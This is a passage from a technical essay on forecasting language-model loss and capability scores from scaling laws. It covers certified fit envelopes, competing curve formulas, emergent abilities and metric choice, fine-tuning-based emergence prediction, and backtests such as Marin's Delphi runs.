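Suppose a region, or box, contains every curve with E between 1.85 and 1.90, A between 0.60 and 0.70, and α between 0.10 and 0.12, with compute in units of the smallest model's. At 10^24 operations, the lowest prediction in the box combines the lowest E and A with the highest α, and comes to 2.11. The opposite corner gives 2.25. The measured loss was 1.93, so every curve in the box misses it by at least 0.18. Adding up these unavoidable misses over the whole ladder gives a lower bound on the fitting error of any curve in the box. The search then proceeds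 as follows:

1. Start with one box that covers all the parameter values under consideration.
2. Split the box with the smallest lower bound in two, and test a curve from each half.
3. Discard any box whose lower bound is worse than the best curve found so far.
4. Repeat until the best curve is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest lower bound that remains.

At that point, no curve in the original box can improve on the best one found by more than the tolerance. A second search finds the highest forecast that any near-minimiser gives for a particular larger model. At each step, it works on the box that allows the highest forecast and discards boxes that cannot contain a near-minimiser. It stops when the box it is working on contains only near-minimisers, to within a small allowance. The same search in reverse finds the lowest forecast. The two searches together give a certified prediction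 envelope, which is guaranteed to contain the forecast of every near-minimiser.

The guarantee requires more computation as parameters are added. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the computation by about 8 for a formula with three parameters and 32 for one with five. Each limit for the artificial data took less than a minute to compute. For the five-parameter formula, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify how close a fit was to the minimum, but certifying envelopes at the necessary precision would have taken more computation than they had available, so the range of 14-fold to 146-fold is not certified.

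Unlike a prediction interval, a certified envelope has no stated probability of containing the next model's loss, and its width depends on the tolerance. A tolerance of 1% is strict for a short ladder. With ten data points and normally distributed errors, a standard likelihood test would not reject a curve at the 5% level until its squared error was nearly 50% above the minimum. The method also treats the measured losses as fixed, although each comes from a single training run. Retraining the models would give somewhat different losses and could shift the whole envelope.

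The guarantee also does not extend to other formulas. In the artificial example, the certified envelope at 3 × 10^23 operations runs from a loss of 0.12 to 0.24. The equation that Mlodozeniec and Frei used to generate the data gives about 0.045 there, well below the envelope. The true curve has no floor, but its slope becomes shallower at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations, and the fitted formula can only represent this slowing as the approach to a floor. Even the best fit missed the points by about 6% on average, three times the noise, which was a warning that the formula might be wrong.

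### Between inference and specification

Like the adjustable ceiling in the earlier example, the floor is formally a matter of inference, because more runs at the same sizes would eventually determine it if the formula were exactly right. In the table above, the curves with the highest and lowest floors differ by at most 0.013 at any size already trained, and by about 0.04 at 10^26 operations. If losses vary between runs by 0.008 at every size, training the whole ladder five times would distinguish these two curves about as well as one run at 10^26, with roughly a twentieth of the compute.

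The formula is only approximately right. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard five-parameter formula to two large sets of runs and found that its predictions were off by about 0.8% on average, even for models within the range of the data. At a loss of 2.0, that would be an error of 0.016, more than the 0.013 gap between the two curves. Fitting the formula shifts the estimated floor to absorb some of this error, and more runs of the same kind won't correct that shift, so part of the uncertainty about the floor is specification uncertainty.

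### Formulas that agree until they bend

Videau and colleagues argue that the standard formula goes wrong because it adds separate terms for model size and data. This implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the standard formula. On the paper's runs, the best value of k was about 0.31. Both versions fitted those runs well, with an R² of 0.992 for the standard formula and 0.998 for the new one. But on three runs with about ten times as much compute as any of those, the standard formula's forecasts were off by 5.17% on average and the new one's by 0.70%. On the S-curve from the hacking example, a 5% error at a loss of 2.0 would shift the result by two logits, enough to turn a 50% pass rate into 12% or 88%.

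The two formulas also give different estimates of the floor, 1.75 and 1.14. Both fit the total loss well, but they divide it differently between a part that shrinks with scale and a part that doesn't. None of the models was large enough for its loss to level off, so the correct division could not be determined from the data. On the other set of runs, the new formula was only slightly more accurate, with an average error far outside the data of 2.31%, compared with 2.46% for the other formula. A third formula with nine parameters was usually less accurate than the new one, so flexibility alone doesn't ensure accurate predictions.

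Test scores can bend much more sharply than loss, and the earlier example with three curves showed that an S-curve and a power law look alike while scores are low. How much data would it take to tell them apart? Where the S-curve gives a pass rate of p, the matching power law is higher by p²/(1 − p). For that gap to equal one standard error, the number of tasks must be

n = ((1 − p)/p)³

That is about 180 tasks at a pass rate of 15%, 6,900 at 5% and 118,000 at 2%. Even these numbers are too low, because the forecaster can adjust the power law's slope, which hides part of the gap.

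A trend can also change slope at some scale, and such a break may leave no trace beforehand. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such trends, borrowed from astrophysics. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is a measure of error, x is the scale and a is the floor. The break is at scale d, c₁ is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the change is. Well below the break, the last factor is almost 1, so the formula is essentially an ordinary power law. The table shows how far the error (above the floor) has fallen below the original trend when c₁ = 1.

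| Scale | Gradual break (f = 1) | Moderate break (f = 0.5) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of d | 9% | 0.5% | less than 0.0001% |
| Half of d | 33% | 11% | 0.01% |
| Ten times d | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Beyond the break, all three cut the error to about a tenth of what the original trend would predict. A developer whose largest model is halfway to a sharp break would have to measure the error to within 0.01% to see any sign of it.

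Caballero and colleagues tested this limit by training small models to add four-digit numbers, using different amounts of training data. They averaged over more than 1,000 random seeds for each amount, which removed nearly all the process uncertainty. Accuracy began to improve faster at about 415 training examples, but they could forecast the later results accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated noise-free data from the fitted curve, they still needed points up to 415. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest scale in the data.

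When the data did include the region around a break, their formula often did well. It extrapolated best of the five formulas they compared on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. But with enough breaks it can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that the forecast will be right.

Some trends reverse direction as models get larger. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites earlier work on tasks where larger models do worse, and on others where the score falls and then recovers in a U shape. A forecaster who has seen only the falling half of the U would wrongly predict that the score will keep falling. If the score measured a dangerous capability, they would report that the risk was shrinking. An ordinary power law can't represent a U, because it only moves in one direction.

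Lee and colleagues point out that a flat run of results can mean that the trend has levelled off for good or that improvement hasn't started yet. Scores close to zero on a hard test usually suggest that improvement hasn't started, but scores stuck at 30% could mean either.

A prediction envelope that allowed for breaks beyond the data would be useless, for the same reason that Lee and colleagues left such breaks out of their intervals. To get an informative envelope, the forecaster has to restrict the list of formulas and justify the restriction by something other than how well the formulas fit the data.

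### How the scoring rule creates shape

A bend can come from the way a test is scored, even when the model's underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose that an answer is k tokens long, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that the tokens are independent. If the evaluator counts only answers that match exactly, the model scores

p^k

The next table takes k = 10 and supposes that p rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

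| Training compute | Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Expected passes in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 10^22 | 60% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 10^23 | 70% | 2.8% | 5.6 |
| 10^24 | 80% | 10.7% | 21 |
| 10^25 | 90% | 34.9% | 70 |

The values in the middle column lie on a straight line, but someone who saw only the exact-match scores of the first three models might conclude that they almost entirely lacked the ability. When answers are longer, exact-match scores rise later and more steeply. With k = 100, a model that gets 90% of tokens right scores 0.003%, and one that gets 99% right scores 37%.

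The forecaster can therefore do better by extrapolating p, the share of tokens the model gets right, and raising the result to the power k, the number of tokens in the answer. But a small percentage error in p becomes roughly k times as large in the score. If the next model gets between 95% and 99% of tokens right, its exact-match score on ten-token answers could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The calculation also assumes that token errors are independent, but a model may be thrown off by its first mistake and make several more, or it may notice its mistakes and correct them, in which case it will do better than p^k.

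### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

This arithmetic is central to a long dispute about emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022: an ability is emergent if models do no better than chance up to some scale and much better than chance beyond that scale. If abilities appear this way, the scores of small models can't be used to predict the improvement.

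Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. When they plotted the same results with continuous measures, such as loss, most curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

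Later work suggests that the metric explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested model checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the answers. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the threshold.

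A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks whose scores still jump under different metrics, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. It also questions how Schaeffer and his co-authors decided what counted as a jump. Their emergence score divides the total gain by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the emergence score is 8.5, because the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10. That is below the cut-off for emergence, even though scores rose 70 points between the last two models.

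Repeated training runs by Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion, since they fell into two groups even under a continuous measure. Together, these results make it hard to argue that every jump is an illusion, but they come from exams and small models, not dangerous-capability tests.

The more important reply for someone judging danger is that the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the dispute is about what a metric means for mastery of the task as well as its mathematical form. An attack on a computer network may need ten steps to work in sequence. A model that completes nine of them has not broken in. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11% to 60%. The scoring rule produces that steep rise, but the danger rises just as steeply because the attack itself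 succeeds or fails as a whole.

The continuous measure is still useful because it can give warning while the all-or-nothing score is close to zero. It may even be the better measure of danger if a skilled attacker works with the model and can complete the one step it gets wrong. But a smooth curve for individual steps is no reason to expect a smooth increase in harm. The forecaster has to assume how many steps an attack needs and how often failures can be repaired, and a wrong assumption about either will make the forecast curve bend at the wrong model size.

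## How can the choice between competing curves be narrowed?

In the earlier example with four models, three curves fitted the results about equally well but forecast pass rates of 25%, 43% and 59% at 10^27 operations. Fitting the same results more carefully can't settle which curve is right, so the developer needs new evidence. This could be a measurement from a larger model, an experiment that makes small models show an ability early, or knowledge from outside the ladder. If several curves still look plausible after that, the forecaster has to combine their forecasts or report them all.

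### Measuring where the curves diverge

At 10^26 operations, a tenth of the compute planned for the new model, the logistic curve gives a pass rate of 26.7%, the power law 30.2% and the capped curve 20.8%. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a score in this range is about three percentage points. The power law and the capped curve are three standard errors apart, but the logistic curve is only one from the power law and two from the capped curve. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about one point, and all three curves are more than three standard errors apart.

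This calculation overstates how much the new result would narrow the choice, because it holds the curves fixed. The forecaster will refit all three curves to include the new result, and a wrong curve can shift a little at every model size to fit it better. The next table assumes that the logistic curve is right and shows how badly each rival would still miss the data on average after its best refit, in standard errors. Chance could easily explain a misfit of less than about two standard errors.

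| Evidence | Capped logistic | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Four existing models, 200 tasks | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Four existing models, 2,000 tasks | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Same four plus one at 10^26, 200 tasks | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Same four plus one at 10^26, 2,000 tasks | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Testing one new model on the original 200 tasks separates the curves slightly better than testing the four existing models on ten times as many tasks. With only those four models, the developer would need about 34,000 tasks to rule out the capped curve as firmly as in the last row.

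The power law isn't ruled out in any row, but fitting a score of 27% at 10^26 requires a shallower slope, which lowers its forecast for 10^27 from nearly 60% to about 51%. With the capped curve excluded, the forecasts range from 43% to 51% instead of from 25% to 59%. The developer still doesn't know which curve is right, but the choice now makes much less difference to the forecast.

Statisticians have a formal version of this approach, called T-optimality. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) explains that Atkinson and Fedorov proposed it in 1975. Their method fixes one model and its parameters, then chooses the measurements that a rival model would fit worst, even with its best-fitting parameters. *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (2016) points out a weakness, which is that this treats one of the models as known. In the example,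 if the capped curve were right instead, the full set of 2,000-task results would contradict the logistic curve by about three standard errors and the power law by three to four. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) studies versions that allow for uncertainty about the true parameters, but warns that even ordinary T-optimal designs are hard to compute except for very simple models. A developer choosing between two or three possible model sizes can instead simulate each option under each curve.

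Random variation between training runs limits how well a single new run can distinguish between the curves. If results vary by 0.3 logits between runs, as the example assumed, a pass rate of 27% varies by about six percentage points, as much as the gap between the logistic and capped curves. Even the 0.17 logits that Madaan and colleagues measured on HumanEval would be about three points. The developer would have to repeat the run at 10^26 to average out this variation, and each repeat would use a tenth as much compute as the planned model.

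*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose such measurements. Eight agent systems were given 30 problems built from the records of completed training runs, and had to find formulas that predicted the results of larger runs. In one version, the agents received all the smaller runs' results at the start. In the other, they saw a list of possible runs with prices, usually based on training compute, and had to decide which results to buy. They could not buy the results they had to predict.

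When the agents had all the results, the systems' median R² ranged from 0.72 to 0.75. When they had to choose which runs to buy, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. The share of attempts that did no better than guessing the average result, or gave no usable answer, rose from 11% to 32%. In the 67 attempts where the agents bought every available run, they did about as well as when they received everything at the start, so the losses came from which runs they bought rather than from having to buy them.

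Spending more didn't reliably help. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent 4% of what all the runs would have cost, while the worst spent 18%. The agents tended to buy cheap runs, which often left out the conditions that mattered for the forecast. In one problem about image models, two cheap runs per design weren't enough to determine how quickly each design improved with more data. Buying a full series for a few designs would have worked only if the others improved at the same rate. Meng and colleagues also tested simple buying rules with a fixed formula. Runs spread across each group's price range gave better forecasts than each group's cheapest runs. These problems were harder than usual because the researchers left out any that a standard power law predicted well.

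### Making a capability appear earlier

A larger run may cost too much, or may be the very thing the developer wants to assess before starting. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for evidence in models that still perform at the level of guessing. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it would with ordinary prompting, and that more fine-tuning data moves it earlier still. Their method uses this pattern in reverse:

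1. Take a series of small models, or checkpoints from one training run, whose pretraining losses are known.
2. Fine-tune each on different numbers of example answers and test it.
3. For each number of examples, estimate the loss at which the score begins to rise.
4. Fit a curve to how that loss changes with the number of examples, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

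They describe the score as flat until the loss L falls below a threshold T, and as a straight line after that:

score = B + A·max(T − L, 0)

Here B is the starting score and A is the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples n:

T(n) = k·(log n)^a + c

They call this second formula an emergence law and fit k, a and c together with A and B to all the test results at once. They also allow for a small jump in score that fine-tuning causes by teaching a model trivial habits. For example, a model can score 2.6% on the school mathematics test GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

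Suppose an ability appears once the loss falls below 2.14 with 4,000 examples, and below 2.06 with 500. If a is 1, every eightfold cut in the number of examples lowers the threshold by 0.08. Two more such cuts leave about eight examples, a normal number for a prompt, and lower the threshold to 1.90. The largest model in the first section's ladder had a loss of 1.93, and the ladder's power law reaches 1.90 at about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The ability should therefore appear in a model with two to three times the compute of the largest one so far.

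Snell and colleagues tested this on four standard benchmarks with an open series of models called OpenLLaMA. They fitted the emergence law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored at or near the level of guessing, and compared its predictions with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Every prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, and many were much closer. An error of 0.1 is still large for a safety forecast, because in the first section's ladder, reducing loss by that amount, from 2.03 to 1.93, took ten times as much compute.

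They then removed the most capable checkpoints to see how early the method would still work. It could predict when the ability would appear in models with 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU exam questions, 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, 2.3 times on a grammar test, and only 1.9 times on common-sense questions.

The method also has to assume a functional form, but as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, n, rather than compute. A power law in the logarithm of n predicted better than a power law in n, but Snell and colleagues compared the two on the same four benchmarks that they used to test the method. This is still an improvement, since fine-tuning a small model on a few hundred examples takes far less compute than training a larger one, so a forecaster can check many more points along the curve.

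Their most ambitious forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of 250 to 500 billion. This can't be checked because no Llama 2 model is that large. Nobody seems to have tested the method independently either. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published two years later, still cites the original fourfold result.

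The method might work because fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has, or because it speeds up the learning of a new one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes this as an open question. The answer matters because the forecast assumes that fine-tuning and further pretraining lead to the same ability. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) describe a case where fine-tuning and pretraining give different results. Researchers studying whether models leak private data often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times, although in pretraining a model is usually trained on each document once. The repetition makes the model memorise more, so these experiments overestimate the leakage.

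Dangerous capabilities present further obstacles. The developer needs example solutions to the dangerous task, which may not exist for a long attack on a network. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to work less well when a model has to combine many skills, as agents do. Their checkpoints at each size came from a single training run, but Baherwani and colleagues found that runs of the same size can acquire an ability at very different points. The emergence law also predicts when a score will start to rise, but not how far. A developer could use it to predict that a hacking ability is about to appear, but not to choose between the 25%, 43% and 59% forecasts, because all four models in that example can already solve some tasks.

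### Using knowledge from outside the ladder

A developer can rule out some curves without training anything. For example, it can test the 30% cap by giving human experts 50 randomly chosen tasks, as suggested earlier. If they solve 45, the Wilson interval for the share of solvable tasks starts at 79%. Even a ceiling of 79% would lower the logistic forecast only from 43% to about 40%. Dropping the curve with the 30% cap leaves forecasts of 43% and 59%, which cuts the specification variance from 193 to 64 if the curves are weighted equally. However, the experts' success wouldn't rule out a low ceiling caused by the models' own limitations, such as an inability to keep track of long tasks.

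Engineers often have to predict how a structure will behave under conditions that nobody can test, so they have thought harder than most about when outside knowledge justifies an extrapolation. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) argue that agreement with existing data is never enough, because it shows only that a model works under the conditions already observed. In their account, most engineering models combine a theory that nobody doubts in the setting concerned, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable formulas fitted to data, such as one for how a material stretches. Engineers can safely extrapolate with the whole model if they use each fitted formula only within the range of its data. For instance, they can predict the behaviour of a new building as long as no beam in it stretches further than the beams in the laboratory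 did.

They illustrate this with a simulated weight on a spring, slowed by a damper (a device that resists motion by pushing through a fluid). The forecaster has measurements for weights of mass 1 and 2 and wants to predict the maximum speed of a weight of mass 5. The reliable part is Newton's laws, and the fitted part assumes the damper's resistance is always proportional to speed. This assumption is slightly wrong because the fluid warms up as the damper moves.

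Oliver and colleagues consider three forecasters who know different amounts about the damper. One believes that the formula is exact, but has to reject it because some measurements miss the fitted curve by far more than measurement error could explain, even though the curve looks good. Another knows that the formula is wrong but not why. This forecaster could widen the error bars until they cover all the data, but would have no reason to think that the same error bars apply to a heavier weight.

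The last forecaster has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses its energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less and the formula should be more accurate. Error bars based on the light weight should then be wide enough for the heavy one. Before relying on this idea, the forecaster can test it by fitting each set of measurements separately. The variation in resistance needed to explain the data falls from 0.041 for mass 1 to 0.023 for mass 2, as expected. The true speed for mass 5 was well within the forecaster's predicted range.

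A forecaster who fits a curve to a scaling ladder is usually in the second position. Most forecasters can tell that the curve is approximate, but not what causes the error or whether it grows with scale. The fitted curve is also the part of the forecast that has to extrapolate, so the forecast fails Oliver and colleagues' condition.

A developer can get closer to meeting it by splitting the forecast into parts. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, the rule that every step must succeed will hold for a larger model too. A forecast that the next model will complete 95% of steps, and therefore 60% of attacks, also assumes that failures are independent. The developer can check this assumption now by building ten-step tasks out of easier steps that the current model completes 95% of the time. If the model finishes about 60% of those tasks, the assumption has passed a test at the relevant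 success rate. If it finishes only 40%, the forecast needs correcting. In either case, the 95% figure for the next model is still an extrapolation.

Oliver and colleagues admit that none of this protects against a phenomenon that nobody has recognised. If such a phenomenon affects the prediction but not the measurements, the forecaster won't notice that the tests were inadequate.

### The extrapolator's circle

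The philosopher Daniel Steel calls a more general difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, that people extrapolate when they can't study the target directly. But to know that a substitute is a good guide to the target, they seem to need knowledge of the target that they lack, and if they had that knowledge, they wouldn't need the substitute.

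Steel's solution is to compare the substitute and the target only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, which cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxins to people, so they studied how each species' liver processes the poison. They found that mice neutralise it very effectively at one stage, while rats and humans do not. This made rats the better guide to humans, even though nobody had traced the whole path to cancer in humans.

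These researchers could examine human cells in the laboratory, but before training starts, an AI developer has no part of the larger model to compare with the smaller ones. Once training begins, the developer can compare the larger model's loss and early checkpoints with those of smaller models at similar points, which may show that the larger model is developing differently. Ideally the developer would also compare the internal mechanisms behind a capability, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all the evidence for early signs of these mechanisms is retrospective. Researchers have usually identified the mechanism in a finished model and then looked for traces of it in older checkpoints.

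König and colleagues similarly argue that scaling experiments on small models can show convincingly how small models behave, but no number of them can establish that the pattern continues at a larger scale. In their view, saying that a scaling law exists already implies that the pattern continues, and only a larger run can confirm this. They add that several laws for model size and training data have held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. A run at 10^26 operations confirms the trend only at that scale and with the recipe used. Extrapolating from there to 10^27 is a shorter step than before, but it still has to be justified separately.

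### Averaging the curves

When several curves remain, a forecaster can average their forecasts. Bayesian model averaging, which Draper applied to the *Challenger* data, weights each curve in proportion to its prior plausibility multiplied by the probability it gives the observed results. Li and colleagues do something similar within a single formula. They group the parameter settings that fit well, weight each group, and add the uncertainty within groups to the disagreement between groups.

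Weights of this kind depend on how well each curve fits the existing data, and in the four-model example all three fit almost equally well. If we start with equal weights and compare the best fit of each curve, the weights after 200 tasks are 34% for the logistic curve, 34% for the power law and 32% for the capped curve. With 2,000 tasks and the same pass rates, they would be 41%, 35% and 24%, and the average forecast would rise only from 42% to 44%.

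Stacking, another common method, chooses the weights that would have given the best predictions of results left out of the fit. Those results come from models that already exist. If the forecaster fits the curves to the three smallest models and predicts the fourth, the logistic curve gives 15.2%, the power law 16.0% and the capped curve 13.4%. The measured score was 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. All three predictions are within one standard error of it, so the test doesn't rule out any of the curves. *Don't Hold Out On Me* (2025) discusses the general problem of checking a prediction about a kind of data that doesn't exist yet. The only option then seems to be to design a test around the features that the new data will probably have. For a scaling forecast, a test that predicts across a hundredfold gap in compute, as the real forecast must, is more relevant than one that predicts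 the fourth model from the other three.

Averaging can also produce a wrong forecast with too narrow a spread. Suppose the true curve is a logistic with a ceiling of 50%, which gives 33% at 10^27, but the forecaster has considered only the original three curves. With 40,000 tasks on each of the four existing models, typical results would give about 93% of the weight to the plain logistic curve, because it comes closest to the true curve over the range those models cover. The average forecast would be 42%, and the standard deviation between the curves' forecasts would shrink from 14 points to about 4. The plain logistic curve would probably still pass an ordinary test of fit. With only 200 tasks per model, the average would be just as wrong, but the true value would fall well within the spread.

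Weighting also cannot make up for a curve missing from the list, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. Averaging these three curves could never give a forecast of 80%, even though a sudden improvement beyond 10^25 operations might produce that score. Averaging works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that their errors partly cancel, but the fit to small models does not show whether this is the case.

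The alternative is to report the whole range and say which curve produces each end. This avoids weights that the data can't support and makes clear that a forecast of 25% depends on the ceiling. But like a certified envelope, the range has no probability, and adding an implausible curve can widen it as much as adding a plausible one. The forecaster therefore has to defend the list of curves with evidence, such as the experts' results or a run at 10^26, and include every curve that this evidence hasn't excluded.

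## How well have forecasts for larger models held up, and what breaks them?

A forecaster can test a method on models that already exist by hiding the largest of them. Forecasters call this a backtest, and it has four steps:

1. Leave the results of the largest models out of the data.
2. Choose a curve and fit it to the remaining models.
3. Forecast the hidden results, with an interval for each.
4. Compare the forecasts with what the large models actually scored.

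Average error measures how far the forecasts missed. Coverage, the share of results that fell inside the forecast intervals, shows whether the forecaster knew how uncertain the forecasts were. A forecast that misses by five points is reasonable if its interval ran ten points either way, but overconfident if it ran only one.

Measuring coverage, the share of results that fall inside a forecast's intervals, takes many tests. An interval that is meant to contain 90% of results but contains only 70% will still capture all of three independent results about a third of the time. Large models from one ladder aren't independent tests, because an error in the fitted slope pushes all their forecasts in the same direction. A backtest also looks too good if the forecaster tries several formulas and reports the one that did best, because the hidden results helped choose the formula. Registering the forecast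 before the large run finishes prevents this.

The forecaster also has to decide which models count as the largest. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) runs each backtest twice, once without the runs that used the most compute and once without those that used the most training data. A formula could predict accurately for one kind of growth but not the other.

### Ten times is not a thousand times

A backtest supports only forecasts that extrapolate about as far as it did. In the earlier example with four models, the plain logistic curve and the curve with a 30% cap differ by 0.6 percentage points at 10^25 operations, the size of the largest model. They differ by 6 points at 10^26, 18 at 10^27 and 33 at 10^28. A forecaster who fitted the wrong curve to the three smaller models and predicted the fourth would pass the backtest easily, but could be wrong by 33 points for a model a thousand times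 larger than the fourth.

Backtesting a thousandfold forecast requires fitting the curve only to models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. Models that small usually solve none of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, which leaves nothing to fit. The longest backtests are of loss, because even a tiny model has a measurable loss.

### The record for loss

Marin, an open research project, trained the Delphi series of language models partly to test such forecasts. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast for its largest run, a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 operations. The forecast used models trained with about 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

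In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) scored the team's forecasts for seven large runs. Three used 10^21 operations, three used 10^22, and the largest used 10^23. The average error was 0.018. The largest run's error of 0.2% is about 0.005 for a loss between 2 and 3, so its forecast was more accurate than average if both figures use the same measure of loss.

Li and Liu also fitted the standard Chinchilla-style formula to the 81 smaller runs, and its forecasts for the same seven runs were off by 0.149 on average. On the S-curve from the first section's hacking example, an error of 0.018 would change a 50% pass rate to 41% or 59%, while an error of 0.149 would change it to 5% or 95%. The claim that Delphi's scaling law extrapolates 300 times past the fit is true of one carefully built forecast, but other reasonable forecasts from the same ladder would have failed. Delphi was also one of the four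 ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that disagreed widely at 300 times the largest run's compute.

Li and Liu's own method did best. It used TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables of data, to correct the standard formula's forecasts. Its average error was 0.005 for the runs at 10^21 operations, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. If Delphi had stopped at 10^22, about 33 times beyond the fit, the backtest would not have shown the roughly fivefold increase in error at 10^23. There was only one run at 10^23, so chance may have contributed to the increase. Unlike the Delphi team, Li and Liu made their forecasts after the results were public.

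A similar backtest worked for models of particle collisions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 3 × 10^18 operations, then predicted the loss of five larger models, the biggest with 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%. For each combination of model size and compute, the fit used the best run from several learning rates and random seeds, which reduces the bias from poorly tuned small models.

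A low average error can hide larger errors in the cases that matter. Videau and colleagues held out the 112 runs that used the most compute in one large dataset and refitted several formulas to the rest. The standard formula was off by about 2.3% on average, but by 3.47% for models trained near the best ratio of data to parameters, the ratio a forecaster would normally assume. Their own formula was off by 0.60% on average and by at most 0.9% in any range of ratios.

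Li and Liu also used TabPFN to forecast a run still in progress, a Marin model with about 535 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion at a time. They fixed the forecast on 25 August 2026, using four smaller models and five measurements from the first 4% of the run. By 24 September, the run had produced 14 more measurements and reached 15% of its planned training. The forecast was off by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official scaling law, which used only the four smaller models and assumed a floor of 1.5. TabPFN's advantage came from the early measurements of the run, since with only the smaller models its error was 0.079, worse than the official law's.

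All 14 measurements fell inside the forecast's 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence of good coverage than 14 independent measurements would be, because these are successive points on a single loss curve, and a forecast that is right about one will usually be right about the next. The forecast for the end of training was a loss of 2.03, with a range of 1.85 to 2.46. When Li and Liu last checked, that forecast was still untested and the public log marked the run as crashed.

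Early measurements from a training run don't always improve the forecast for the rest of it. On the seven large Delphi runs, adding the first fifth of each run to the data cut the average forecast error by 56%, but only four of the seven forecasts improved.

### The record for benchmark scores

Forecasts of test scores have held up less well than forecasts of loss, partly because scores depend on more than the probability a model gives the right answer. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* explains this for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 35%. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers share the remaining 65% evenly, but wrong if one of them has 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how scale will change the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one.

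Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the scores follow a simple trend. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to read or showed no trend. The earlier study had also found individual tasks difficult to predict, but it predicted the average error over a group of tasks to within one percentage point for a model that took 20 times as much compute.

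The 39% figure describes the shapes of trends and isn't a success rate for forecasts. For example, Lourie and his co-authors count an S-shaped jump as irregular, but a forecaster who expected an S-curve might still predict it, at least once the rise had begun.

Lourie and colleagues also show that trends can differ between research groups, which is more worrying for a forecaster. They compared two groups that had trained models on some of the same data and tested them on ten of the same tasks, and they show three tasks where the trends looked different. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one group's results but rose cleanly in the other's. The groups' tests differed in the number of answer choices, among other details. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because its models covered too narrow a range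 of loss. A developer therefore can't assume that a task will scale predictably just because it did for someone else.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* replied in December 2025 that scores can be predictable when the training recipe stays fixed. The researchers, who were at Apple, skipped loss altogether and related accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

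−log Q = A / C^α

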